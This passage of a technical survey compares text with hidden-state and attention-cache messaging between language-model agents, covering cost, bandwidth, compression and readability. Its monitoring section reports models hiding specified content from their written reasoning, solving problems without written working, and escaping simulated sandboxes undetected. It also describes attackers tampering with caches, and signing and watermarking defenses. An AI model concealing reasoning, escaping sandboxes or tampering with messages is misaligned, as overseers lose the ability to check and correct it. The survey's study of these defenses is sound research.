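| With an attention cache | 50 trillion | 31 trillion | 62% |

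Grafting saves more than a third of the operations that text requires, mostly because no agent writes or rereads the message. It would need less than a quarter as many operations as text only if the message were longer than about 2,800 tokens.

Ramesh and Li's reasoning tests compared grafting with a two-round debate, which takes more computation than a single message because both agents answer twice. If every response is 500 tokens long and both models have 8 billion parameters, grafting uses 46% as many operations as the debate. It also cuts the number of serial steps from 1,000 to 500, assuming the debaters write at the same time.

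### LatentMAS is faster than a text team but usually slower than one model

Zou and colleagues report that, in the chain of agents, LatentMAS runs on average 4 times as fast as a text team and produces 70.8% fewer output tokens. In the group of specialists, it runs on average 4.3 times as fast and produces 83.7% fewer output tokens. The speedups for individual Qwen3 models and tasks range from 1.9 to 7.7 times. When they ran the text agents on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models quickly, LatentMAS was still 2.6 to 7 times as fast.

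These figures compare one team with another. The same results include a single model working alone, which is usually faster than both. With Qwen3-14B in the chain, the times in seconds were:

| Task | One model | LatentMAS | Text team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 338 | 1,136 | 5,125 |
| GSM8K | 536 | 1,952 | 3,729 |
| MedQA | 1,360 | 1,420 | 4,142 |
| MBPP+ | 2,410 | 2,400 | 8,728 |
| 2025 competition math | 1,040 | 1,473 | 5,184 |

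Across both arrangements and all three sizes of Qwen3, LatentMAS was slower than the single model in 40 of 48 comparisons. In the chain, it typically took about 1.4 times as long. The extra time may be worthwhile where the team is more accurate, as it often was in these tests. *Agent Primitives*, which also passes caches within its teams, has a similar overhead, taking 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as a single agent according to Liu.

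Output token counts understate computation because they leave out latent steps. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-14B, the text team wrote 2,985 tokens per question and LatentMAS wrote 426, a reduction of 86%. If each of the four agents had taken the maximum of 80 latent steps, the LatentMAS total would have been 746 tokens and latent steps, still a reduction of 75%.

The token counts don't fully explain the times, either. In the same test, the single model wrote 773 tokens, more than LatentMAS, but finished in less than a third of the time. The text team wrote about four times as many tokens as the single model and took 15 times as long. Part of the extra time comes from each agent reading its own prompt and working with a longer context. The software may also have processed fewer questions at once when it ran a team. If so, the measured speedups partly reflect the test setup and could change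 on another server.

### What the complexity theorem assumes

Zou and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the speedup. Their Theorem 3.4 gives the time an agent needs for m latent steps after an input of t tokens as

O((d²m + dm² + dtm)L)

where d is the width of the hidden states and L is the number of layers. The O means that the expression describes how the time grows and leaves out constant factors. The d²m term comes from the feed-forward networks, and the other two come from attention. An agent that writes m′ tokens has the same formula with m′ in place of m, plus a term d|V|m′ for scoring a vocabulary of size |V|. For equal numbers of steps, the two costs are therefore nearly the same.

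The large advantage appears when the proof sets m′ to d × m / log |V|, a value taken from Theorem 3.1, the counting argument with three values per dimension. At the paper's ratio of 377 for Qwen3-8B, text agents would need about 15,000 tokens to match 40 latent steps. The text agents in the experiments wrote far fewer. On ARC-Challenge, four Qwen3-8B agents wrote 2,252 tokens in total, or about 560 each.

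The theorem shows that text would take a great deal of computation if it had to reproduce everything the latent steps could represent. It also leaves out the time to read the input, which is the same for both methods and was the largest item in our example.

### Keeping the text and reusing the cache

Another group of systems keeps the message as text and saves only the computation needed to reread it. The sender still writes every word, and the receiver gets the same words along with a cache for them. Liu distinguishes this from a channel designed to convey more meaning than text, since the cache is meant to avoid repeating computation.

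The amount of rereading can grow quickly. If ten agents each write 500 tokens and read everything their predecessors wrote, they write 5,000 tokens in total but reread 22,500. The rereading takes 360 trillion operations, compared with 80 trillion for the writing.

Ordinary serving software can reuse a cache when two prompts begin with the same text. This rarely helps between agents, because each agent has its own instructions before the shared message, and these change the message's keys and values.

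KVCOMM estimates how much a different beginning changes the cache. It stores a base cache for a piece of text, computed without any surrounding context, and a collection of earlier examples called anchors. For each anchor, it has measured the difference between the base cache and the cache that the agent computed in full. When a new message arrives, the system estimates its keys as

k̂ = k + Σᵢ wᵢ Δkᵢ

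where k is the base key after correction for position, Δkᵢ is the measured difference for anchor i, and wᵢ is larger for anchors whose embeddings are closer to those of the new message. It treats values in the same way, without the position correction. If no anchor is close enough, the agent reads its whole prompt normally, and the result becomes a new anchor.

Ye and colleagues describe the average speedup in producing a first token with three agents as about 6.7 times, but that figure comes from the longest inputs and outputs they tested. With the shortest, the speedup was 2.24 times. In a test with five agents, the last agent's wait fell from 429 to 55 milliseconds, while the first agent, which had little to reuse, gained only 11%. Accuracy mostly stayed within about two points of normal, though it fell by five points on a programming test with two agents.

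The saving is small compared with the time spent writing. Each agent in the five-agent test wrote 512 tokens, which would take almost 11 seconds at 21 milliseconds per token. Saving 374 milliseconds shortens the last agent's turn by about 3%.

In *RelayCaching*, Geng, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the cache that the sender filled while writing the message with the one the receiver would have computed, and found them mostly very similar. The largest differences were in the values of the middle layers, at a few positions. Their system therefore reuses the sender's cache and recomputes only the middle layers, at positions that differ a lot or that later tokens attend to heavily. It reused more than 80% of the cache and produced the first token up to 4.7 times as fast, with little loss of accuracy.

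These two methods need copies of the same model. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reuses caches between models that share an architecture but differ in fine-tuning. Reusing the whole cache badly damaged accuracy, which fell by more than half for most model pairs on one question-answering test. But when layers were reused one at a time, only about 11% of them caused a large drop. DroidSpeak therefore recomputes a continuous block of layers that covers the sensitive ones and reuses the rest. A continuous block works better than scattered layers because each switch from reuse back to computation starts from the other model's hidden states and introduces new errors.

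Reading became 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast (2.1 times on average), and a server could handle up to four times as many requests. The benefit is greatest with long inputs. On an A100, an older NVIDIA processor, reusing the full cache of a 40,000-token input cut Llama-3.1-8B's reading time from 4 seconds to 0.08 seconds, a significant saving even compared with the time needed to write an answer.

### The cost of preparing a channel

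Some channels take little computation to set up. LatentMAS computes its alignment matrix once, which for Qwen3-8B takes about 10 trillion operations, or about as many as generating 600 tokens. Ramesh and Li trained the optional linear map for grafting with ten passes over 3,072 sentences. DroidSpeak needs about three hours on one A100 to find the sensitive layers for a pair of 8-billion-parameter models, or about one hour if it tests layers two at a time.

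Training an adapter takes far more computation. Fu and colleagues trained the Cache-to-Cache fuser on 500,000 examples. Doing the same for two 8-billion-parameter models, with 1,000 tokens per example, would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 17 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Neither model's weights change, but training still requires running both models forward and sending error signals back through the receiver. This takes about 6 operations per token for each of one model's 8 billion parameters.

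Each use of the channel could save at most the 16 trillion operations needed to write and reread a 500-token message. The adapter would have to replace about 1.5 million messages to save as many operations as its training used, and more if we count the operations needed to run it. It would reduce waiting time from the first message it replaced.

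## Bytes sent by each channel and how far they can be cut

Operation counts leave out the time needed to send a message between machines. That time is negligible for text, as Liu assumes, but sending an attention cache can take longer than the time the cache saves.

### The weight of 1,000 positions

Suppose both agents are copies of Qwen3-8B and store each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. At 4.35 bytes per token, 1,000 tokens of English take up about 4 kilobytes. A last-layer hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes, so 1,000 of them take up about 8 megabytes. The attention cache has 73,728 numbers per position, or 147,456 bytes, so 1,000 positions take up 147 megabytes, about 34,000 times as much as the text.

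| Message | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens of text | 4 KB | 0.03 ms | Under 0.001 ms |
| One hidden state | 8 KB | 0.07 ms | Under 0.001 ms |
| 64 hidden states | 524 KB | 4 ms | 0.04 ms |
| Cache of one layer, 1,000 positions | 4 MB | 33 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 1,000 last-layer hidden states | 8 MB | 66 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Full cache, 1,000 positions | 147 MB | 1.2 s | 12 ms |

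Even the single vector that grafting sends is twice the size of 1,000 tokens of text, and an eight-vector message like Interlat's would be 66 kilobytes.

The cache has the most storage capacity of any channel and therefore also takes the most bytes to send, but most of those bytes are redundant. It is computed from 1,000 tokens and can't contain more information than they do, which is at most 17,200 bits, or about 2 kilobytes.

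Some papers count text in a way that hides this difference. The KITE system of Zhang and colleagues sends the cache of a single layer. They count 7.1 million numbers per question for text agents on ARC-Easy and 2.8 million for KITE. Their count for text includes every number in each token's embedding, which the receiver can look up for itself. The text is about 1,700 tokens, or 7.5 kilobytes, while KITE's 2.8 million numbers take up 5.6 megabytes, about 750 times as much.

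### When a transfer pays for itself

Sending an internal state saves time if

time saved > setup + transfer + alignment + injection

Setup prepares the message, including any compression. Transfer time is the message's size divided by the bandwidth, plus network delay. Alignment converts the message for a different model, and injection loads it into the receiver's memory.

The time a cache saves depends on what it replaces. At the speeds Ye and colleagues measured, a cache that replaces a newly written 500-token message saves about ten seconds, which easily justifies a 1.2-second transfer. A cache that replaces a forwarded 1,000-token prompt saves only about 0.14 seconds.

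Ibrahim (2026), in *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU*, gives a simple threshold for that second case. If a cache takes up s bytes per position and the receiver can read R tokens per second, sending the cache is faster only when the bandwidth exceeds

B* = s × R

The length of the prompt cancels out because transfer time and rereading time are both proportional to it. At a reading speed of about 7,000 tokens per second, the threshold for Qwen3-8B is 8 gigabits per second. If the receiver ran at half of an H100's peak speed, it would read about 31,000 tokens per second, and the threshold would rise to 36 gigabits per second. Sending a cache is therefore harder to justify when the receiver has a faster processor.

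On a single chip, the transfer takes almost no time. In *QKVShare*, Honavar and GVSL (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on a laptop's graphics processor with a shared context of about 3,900 tokens. The receiver took 1,030 milliseconds to produce its first token when it reread the context, 27 milliseconds when it restored a 16-bit copy of the cache, and 25 milliseconds with a 4-bit copy. QKVShare's own hand-off, which ran in different software, took 397 milliseconds, including about 164 milliseconds to compress the cache to 4 bits and load it into the receiver. Each total is the median of two runs.

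Between servers, whether loading a cache is faster than recomputing it depends on the whole path, not just the cable. Ibrahim studied a cache store shared by several copies of GLM-5.3, a large current model. Loading the cache of a 16,000-token prompt took 0.88 seconds, while recomputing it took 0.31. The store delivered at most 1.71 gigabytes per second, below the threshold of 2.53. Splitting the store across eight server programs raised the bandwidth to 10.76 gigabytes per second, but loading still took 0.40 seconds, about 0.33 of which was scheduling and other fixed overhead. With that overhead, loading would be slower than recomputing at any bandwidth for prompts shorter than about 17,000 tokens. Loading did free the processors for other requests, which matters on a busy server.

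Over a slow link, sending the text and rereading it is usually faster than sending the cache. At 1 gigabit per second, the cache of our 1,000-token prompt takes 1.2 seconds to arrive, more than eight times as long as rereading the prompt. In *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, Prasanna (2026) calculates how fast a link between distant sites must be before sending the cache is faster than recomputing it. For a 70-billion-parameter model in which every query head has its own keys and values, the threshold is 74 to 111 gigabits per second. It falls to 9 to 14 gigabits per second if eight query heads share each set. Prasanna works for a network operator, which would profit from more traffic, but concludes that at list prices recomputing a cache costs less than sending it. Sending becomes cheaper when processors are scarce and many requests reuse the same cache.

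If a system builds a cache specifically for sharing, it also has to recover the time spent building it. According to *KVShareArena* (2026), this takes

build time / (reread time − time to use the cache − transfer time)

reads. Suppose building and rereading each take 0.14 seconds and using the loaded cache takes no time. The cache then pays for itself on the second read at 100 gigabits per second and on the seventh at 10 gigabits. At 1 gigabit it never does, because each transfer takes longer than the reread it replaces.

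The receiver can rebuild a cache that includes latent steps from the prompt text and the vectors that the sender fed back as inputs, which take the place of tokens in those steps. For a 1,000-token prompt and 40 latent steps, the full cache is 153 megabytes, while the text and the 40 vectors take about 0.33 megabytes. If both agents run copies of the same model, the rebuilt cache matches the original apart from rounding differences, but the receiver has to process all 1,040 positions.

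### Dropping layers, rank and precision

A system can shrink a cache by dropping layers or positions, or by reducing rank or numerical precision. Shi and colleagues report that KVComm makes messages up to three times smaller by sending only selected layers. KITE's one-layer message is 36 times smaller than the full cache for the Qwen3 models.

Reducing rank means describing the keys and values with fewer independent numbers. Some recent models do this by design. In GLM-5.3, each layer stores one short vector per token, and every head derives its keys and values from that vector. Its cache takes 48 kilobytes per token at 8 bits per number, a third of the size of Qwen3-8B's at 16 bits, although GLM-5.3 is a much larger model. Other models use full attention in only some of their layers. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that this cuts the rate at which a server produces cache data about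 tenfold, which makes it feasible to send caches between data centers.

Precision is the number of bits used for each number. *Q-KVComm* (Kriuk and Ng, 2025) keeps 70% of the layers and measures how much rounding distorts each one before setting its precision. The most sensitive 30% get 8 bits per number, the least sensitive 30% get 4, and the rest get 6. The system divides the range between the smallest and largest values into equal steps and sends the index of the nearest step. When the sender and receiver are different models, it also rescales the sender's numbers to match the mean and spread of the receiver's.

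Kriuk and Ng report messages 5.1 to 6.9 times smaller. These figures look high for a 16-bit cache. Keeping 70% of the layers at an average of 6 bits would make such a cache 16 / (0.7 × 6) = 3.8 times smaller, but they report 5.7 at that setting, so they probably compared it with a 32-bit cache. The evidence on quality is also weak, because they tested only models with 1.1 and 1.5 billion parameters and report the answers' coherence and similarity to the question, not their accuracy. The sender also extracts key facts and sends them as text, which could account for some of the receiver's performance.

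### Dropping positions: Orthogonal BackFill

*When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026) shrinks LatentMAS messages by dropping positions. In a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents, each sender forwards everything it inherited and all 40 of its latent steps, but only 32 positions from its own prompt. It chooses the prompt positions that its latent steps attended to most, either separately for each head or once per layer.

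Dropping positions distorts attention because the remaining weights still have to add up to one. If the dropped positions had a share D of the receiver's attention, every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − D). The resulting error in attention's output is

D × (average dropped value − average kept value)

where attention weights both averages. Orthogonal BackFill (OBF) tries to restore some of what is missing. For each head, it takes the values at the dropped positions and subtracts the part that a combination of the kept values could already express. It finds the two or four main directions in what remains and condenses them into one vector. It then multiplies this vector by the ratio of dropped to kept attention and adds it to every kept value. The keys stay the same.

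The table gives results for the version that chooses positions for each head. The average covers seven benchmarks and leaves out two sets of 30 competition math problems, which Li and colleagues consider too small to be conclusive.

| Message | Size per hand-off | GPQA | MedQA | HumanEval+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 290 MB | 39.3% | 61.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Selected positions | 62 MB | 33.3% | 59.0% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
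| Selected positions with OBF | 61 MB | 34.0% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Latent steps and four opening tokens | 35 MB | 29.8% | 57.2% | 64.6% | 65.9% |

The agents kept between 9.9% and 20.2% of the prompt positions, depending on the benchmark. With OBF, their accuracy was 98% to 108% of the full cache's on eight of the nine benchmarks, and 81% to 87% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The highest accuracy ratios come from the two small math sets.

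In this version, OBF recovered about half of the average loss from dropping positions. With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, dropping them lowered the average score by less than one point, so OBF had little to recover. Every agent in these tests had the question in its own prompt, so the dropped positions contained mostly text that the receiver could read anyway.

OBF also added about 1.1 seconds of processing per question compared with sending the full cache, while saving about 680 megabytes over the three hand-offs. By the break-even rule, it saves time overall only on links slower than about 5 gigabits per second. At 100 gigabits per second, it would cut transfer time by only 0.05 seconds. Dropping positions without OBF added almost no time.

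Li and colleagues compared this with rounding the full cache to 4 bits. Rounding made the message 3.7 times smaller but lowered the score on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, by 6.7 points. The layer-based version of OBF made the message 4.6 times smaller and scored 0.2 points above the full cache on the same benchmark.

### Letting the receiver's question choose

*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tests compression when the senders have private information. Three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens of different Wikipedia pages, and a fourth has to answer a question that draws on all three agents' pages, such as the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states. With Qwen3-8B, the three full caches would take up at least 17.7 gigabytes and leave no room in the receiver's context window for its answer.

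In their method, CacheBack, the receiver tells each sender what it needs to know. In these tests that is simply the task question. The sender appends it to its finished cache and measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to each earlier position. A plain average would undervalue a position that matters to only one part of the question, such as Alaska's elevation. CacheBack therefore uses the score

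score = Q × C²

where Q is the average attention. C is about 1 when all the question's tokens attend to a position equally, and it grows when the attention comes from only a few of them. The sender keeps the highest-scoring passages and its 40 latent steps.

| Message to the Qwen3-8B receiver | Fully correct answers | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19 s |
| Written reports | 41% | 612 s |
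| 1 in 4 positions | 55% | 192 s |
| 1 in 16 positions | 46% | 131 s |
| 1 in 128 positions | 23% | 106 s |

The times include waiting, since all 50 questions arrived at once on eight H100s. The "94%" in the title refers to keeping one position in 16. CacheBack's lead of 14.7 points over written reports has a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 28.0 points. The comparison somewhat favors CacheBack, because keeping one position in four was the best of seven compression settings. Across the four model families that Rossi and colleagues tested, the average lead was 13.5 points, with an interval of 6.5 to 20.3.

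Accuracy depends on which positions the senders choose. When they sent one in 16 positions but selected them using an unrelated question, accuracy fell from 46% to 23%, close to the score without a message.

For each selected position, CacheBack sends one input vector, which is 18 times smaller than the position's cache. The receiver reads these vectors as part of its prompt. The sender could replace the vectors for ordinary tokens with token IDs. On a 300-megabit Wi-Fi link, this would cut the transfer from 664 to 9 milliseconds, and nearly all of the remaining time would be spent sending the 40 latent vectors. Apart from those vectors, the message is a set of excerpts from the sender's documents. Much of CacheBack's advantage may therefore come from copying relevant passages instead of writing a report, and a text channel could copy them too.

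### Why a smaller message can do better

Attention divides its weight among all available positions, so irrelevant ones can draw weight away from useful ones. The clearest example is Ministral 3 14B, whose context window is large enough for every position from all three senders. The full message contained 96% of the facts in the reference answers, and the receiver got 44% of the questions fully right. When the message kept only one position in 32, it contained 92% of the facts, but the receiver got 59% of the questions fully right.

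Gemma 4 12B didn't show this effect. It scored 62% with every position and 59% with one in four. For a model that handles long inputs well, selection mainly saves time and memory. Keeping too few positions removes evidence, and Gemma's score fell to 15% with one position in 128.

KITE's results suggest that extra layers can also be harmful, since accuracy generally fell as Zhang and colleagues sent more of them. On HumanEval+, a solver that received one layer gave its top token a probability of around 90% throughout its answer. With the full cache, this probability fell below 50%. The extra layers made the solver less certain, either by adding conflicting information or just by disrupting its own processing of the question.

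## Whether people can read and check the messages

When agents communicate in text, developers can read the logged messages to help trace an error. If the solver picks the wrong juice carton, a developer can read the planner's message, "Compute the price per ounce first", and see that the advice was sound. If the planner sent its attention cache instead, the log for a 100-token prompt would contain about 7.4 million numbers, which the developer couldn't read directly.

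Monitoring programs also rely on readable text. A monitor is often another language model that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning, and can block an action before it causes harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies how well this works. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that systems that reason in human language give overseers a rare chance to spot an intent to misbehave, but warned that this chance may not last.

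A log of text messages doesn't always show why the sender wrote them, but it contains everything the sender passed on. With an internal-state channel, a readable log may be incomplete, and how much is missing depends on the vectors sent. If the sender passes only the cache of its prompt, people can still read the prompt. Anyone with the same model can recompute the cache from the prompt and check that it matches the one sent, apart from rounding. Checking every message this way would cancel out the computation saved by sending the cache, but a developer could check a sample.

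Latent steps produce no text, so after 40 steps in LatentMAS, the log holds 40 vectors and their cache entries. To interpret them, people have to train classifiers to detect particular information, get the model to write readable text alongside them, or replace the message with another and see whether the answer changes.

### What classifiers find in hidden states

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examined a four-agent system on math, science and programming questions. Linear classifiers could identify the task and each agent's role almost perfectly from the hidden states alone.

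An overseer learns very little from this. In a system like LatentMAS, each agent's prompt contains its role and the question, so the developer already knows both. The developer wants to know what the planner concluded about the cartons.

The study also found that signs of whether an answer would be correct were strongest in the middle layers, so a monitor might use them to flag doubtful answers. But these signs were just as strong in a single agent working alone, so they come from the underlying model, not from the agents' collaboration. The agents' hidden states were also highly redundant with one another, which fits the finding that swapping messages often makes little difference when every agent has the question.

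Most of the available space in the hidden states was effectively unused. Zou and colleagues had drawn a more optimistic conclusion from 300 medical questions, where the vectors from latent steps covered roughly the same region as those from written answers and extended beyond it. The average cosine similarity between vectors was 0.09 to 0.11 for latent steps and 0.13 to 0.16 for text, which they take as a sign of richer content. But random vectors would also have a similarity close to zero, so a low value doesn't show that the vectors contain more information.

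### LatentMAS's debug mode

LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that produces text for people to read. Each agent takes its latent steps as usual and also writes a text response from the same prompt and inherited cache, but the next agent receives only the latent version. The text is therefore a second attempt at the same task, not a translation of the latent steps.

Zou and colleagues tested whether this debug text is a reliable guide by judging it by hand for 80 school math problems that LatentMAS had answered correctly and 20 that it had answered incorrectly. The text was correct for 77 of the 80 and contained an error for 18 of the 20.

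This is less useful as a warning system than it looks, because wrong answers are much rarer in normal use. LatentMAS scored 95.2% on this benchmark with the same model. At that accuracy, 1,000 questions would produce about 43 justified alarms and 36 false ones, and someone would still have to judge whether each text was correct.

The correlation also doesn't show that the text faithfully reports what the latent steps contain. The same model produces the text and the latent steps from the same question, so a confusing question could make both go wrong. A useful baseline would be text from a copy of the model that never received the cache, but the paper doesn't include one.

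One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. In the question, a doll costs as much as three action figures, and the same sentence adds, without a comma, that a red car is $4. The toys are worth $50 in total, but LatentMAS answered $54 because it added the price of a car to the price of the doll. Zou and colleagues trace the error to the refiner's text, which contains the wrong formula, but the critic's text had already made the doll's price depend on the car. Every agent also had the confusing sentence in its prompt, so each could have misread it independently.

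The planner's text is no better as a record of what the critic received. The planner's text listed the doll's cost as something to calculate. The critic was instructed to copy out the plan, but it wrote three general steps that don't mention the doll. Either the planner's latent steps differed from its text, or the critic failed to recover them.

*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* gives another reason for caution, because it reports that completely removing the transfer between agents left accuracy on math and science questions about the same or improved it. With no transfer, the final answer can't depend on the earlier agents' latent steps, yet their debug texts might still predict it. On programming tasks, latent collaboration beat a single agent, but agents that communicated in text did substantially better.

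A stronger test of faithfulness would be to change the latent steps and see whether the text changes to match. Another would be to give the next agent the text instead of the cache and see whether it reaches the same answers. Even faithful text would slow the system down, because every agent would have to write a full response, and LatentMAS saves time mostly by avoiding that.

### Readable text can leave things out too

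The comparison so far is too favorable to text, because a readable message may omit what drove an answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

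Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. An agent with this ability could send another agent a right or wrong answer with no written trace of how it reached it.

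Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so its result doesn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of such control as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase this control. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also reasoned better without writing out their reasoning, so OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

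Text is still easier to oversee than vectors. A model can do unwritten reasoning before sending either a cache or a sentence, but people can at least read the sentence.

A monitor that can't read agents' reasoning or messages has to judge them by their actions. AISI tested such a monitor by telling models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can access. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. These figures don't show how many escapes a monitor that could also read the reasoning would have caught.

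### A visible statement with a cache attached

One compromise is to send a cache along with a short statement that people can read. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies a team of specialists that each read part of the evidence. Each specialist writes a statement for the record and sends its full cache, including five latent steps, to a coordinator that gives the answer. A verifier reads the statements and can exclude a specialist.

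On 65 problems with split evidence, a Qwen3-4B coordinator answered 33.8% correctly with the caches and 23.1% with only the statements. This difference could be due to chance, but Qwen3-8B gained 15 points on the same problems, and on 7,405 HotPotQA questions the 4B and 8B models gained 21 and 15 points. The settings put the text agents at a disadvantage by limiting each output to 32 tokens. The caches totaled 279 MB per problem.

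An attacker who alters a specialist's cache can steer or ruin the coordinator's answer while the visible statement still looks plausible. In one test, this tampering cut accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7%. The verifier can't catch it because it never examines the cache. Brito and Baquero also tried software that looks for caches with abnormal numbers. It detected crude changes but missed careful ones, and a trained detector did no better than discarding caches at random.

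They therefore propose checking whether anyone has changed the cache since the specialist sent it, without trying to interpret its contents:

1. The specialist's software computes a digest of the cache, a 256-bit fingerprint that changes if any part of the cache changes.
2. It lists this digest in a manifest, together with the specialist's identity, the session, the model, the dimensions of the cache and a digest of the visible statement.
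3. It combines the manifest with a secret key to produce an authentication code, using a standard method called HMAC.
4. Before the coordinator uses the cache, its software recomputes the digest and the code, and rejects the cache if either doesn't match.

In tests, this check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Rejecting a cache lowers accuracy only slightly if the other agents can do without it. On 100 HotPotQA questions, an altered cache lowered accuracy from 47% to 16%. Discarding the cache raised accuracy to 45%, and replacing it with that specialist's written statement raised it to 46%.

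Brito and Baquero acknowledge that the check does not protect against an attacker who controls the specialist, because the specialist's software will sign a harmful cache and the coordinator will accept it. More generally, the code proves that a statement and a cache belong together, but not that they agree. A specialist could write "the larger carton is cheaper" and attach a cache that leads the coordinator to the smaller one. The check also covers exact bytes, so a system that compresses or converts the cache in transit has to sign the new version.

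*KVMARK* (2026) puts a watermark into the keys and values in the cache. The operator holds a master secret and gives each agent its own secret key, from which the agent can't work out the others' keys. The watermark is "fragile", meaning that changes to the cache should damage it. Like the manifest, it can reveal tampering but doesn't help anyone read the message.

### HyLaT: answers in text, reasoning in vectors

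The state deltas of Tang and colleagues are the easiest mixed design to oversee because they accompany a full text message, but the agent still has to write that whole message. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the writing by moving the reasoning into vectors and keeping only the conclusion in text. An agent takes six latent steps, marks the end of the latent part, and then writes something like "My answer is A". The other agents receive both parts.

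A model has to learn to do this, and training has two stages. In the first, a single model processes each question twice. Once it writes out its reasoning and the answer in words, and once it produces six vectors followed by the answer. The loss is

L = α L_hybrid + β L_text + γ L_align

where α, β and γ are weights. L_hybrid rewards the correct answer after the vectors, and L_text rewards the correct reasoning and answer in words. No one knows what the right vectors are, so the third term supplies an indirect target:

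L_align = average over layers of ‖h_text − h_vectors‖

Here h_text and h_vectors are the model's hidden states in the two versions, just before it gives the answer. The six vectors should therefore leave the model in nearly the same state as the written reasoning would, but they needn't preserve the reasoning's steps. In the second stage, two agents practice two-round conversations so that each learns to use the other's vectors.

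Mou and colleagues tested this in two-round debates between three copies of Llama-3.2-1B, using 300 questions from each of eight datasets. The table gives the agents' average accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no added training | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.2 s |
| Text, same training data | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 s |
| Vectors only until the last round, same training data | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 s |
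| HyLaT | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 s |

The paper reports that HyLaT used 13.3 times fewer tokens than the most efficient text method, but that method had no added training. Compared with text agents trained on the same data, HyLaT used seven times fewer tokens and was 3.7 times as fast, with slightly lower accuracy. Most of its lead over untrained text agents comes from training. The lead averaged 12.3 points on the five datasets it was trained on and 1.7 points on the other three.

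Both stages of training matter. Without the second, accuracy fell to 43.6%, and 22% of the outputs had formatting errors. When Mou and colleagues removed the text from the first round of a trained HyLaT team, accuracy fell to 50.3%, so the agents depended on the visible answers. But agents trained without first-round text scored 56.2%, so that text isn't essential to the task.

Since each question involves six messages, the visible part of a message averages at most 12 tokens. A person can see which agent changed its answer and when, but not why. Liu recommends a similar division, with text for final answers and justifications, and vectors for intermediate signals. But a monitor would often find a mistake or a bad intention first in those signals. HyLaT's text also omits the justifications.

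It also isn't clear how much the agents use one another's vectors. In the second round, an agent's first latent step attended mostly to the other agent's vectors, but Mou and colleagues note that attention doesn't prove a causal effect. Accuracy held up when they added moderate noise to the vectors. They attribute this to the text, which keeps the answer intact, but accuracy would also hold up if the vectors mattered little. Replacing the vectors with ones from a different question would help settle this. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the latent channel "remains opaque", though they found that its vectors cluster by subject, much as the ICML study could identify the task.

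HyLaT agents can work with text-only agents, which read the visible text of their answers. In mixed groups, accuracy rose as HyLaT agents replaced text-only ones, so developers could introduce HyLaT gradually. However, Mou and colleagues have so far tested only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and HyLaT doesn't run on the serving program vLLM.

### What agents can exchange today

Agents from different companies mostly exchange text, files and structured data. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects models to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025, connects agents from different developers. Neither protocol defines a message type for hidden states or attention caches. A developer could attach a cache as a file, but the receiver would need software that can load it and either the same model or a suitable adapter.

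Commercial model services are more restrictive still. They return text and requests to use tools, and some also return the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Many keep attention caches to make repeated prompts cheaper, but these stay on the provider's servers. OpenAI can also return a model's reasoning in encrypted form. Developers can send this back with the next request, but they can't read it, and only OpenAI's systems can use it.

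These limits apply to customers. A provider that runs several copies of one model on its own servers has full access to their internals and meets most of the conditions under which Liu recommends internal-state channels. It could use these channels between agents without changing the text its customers see.
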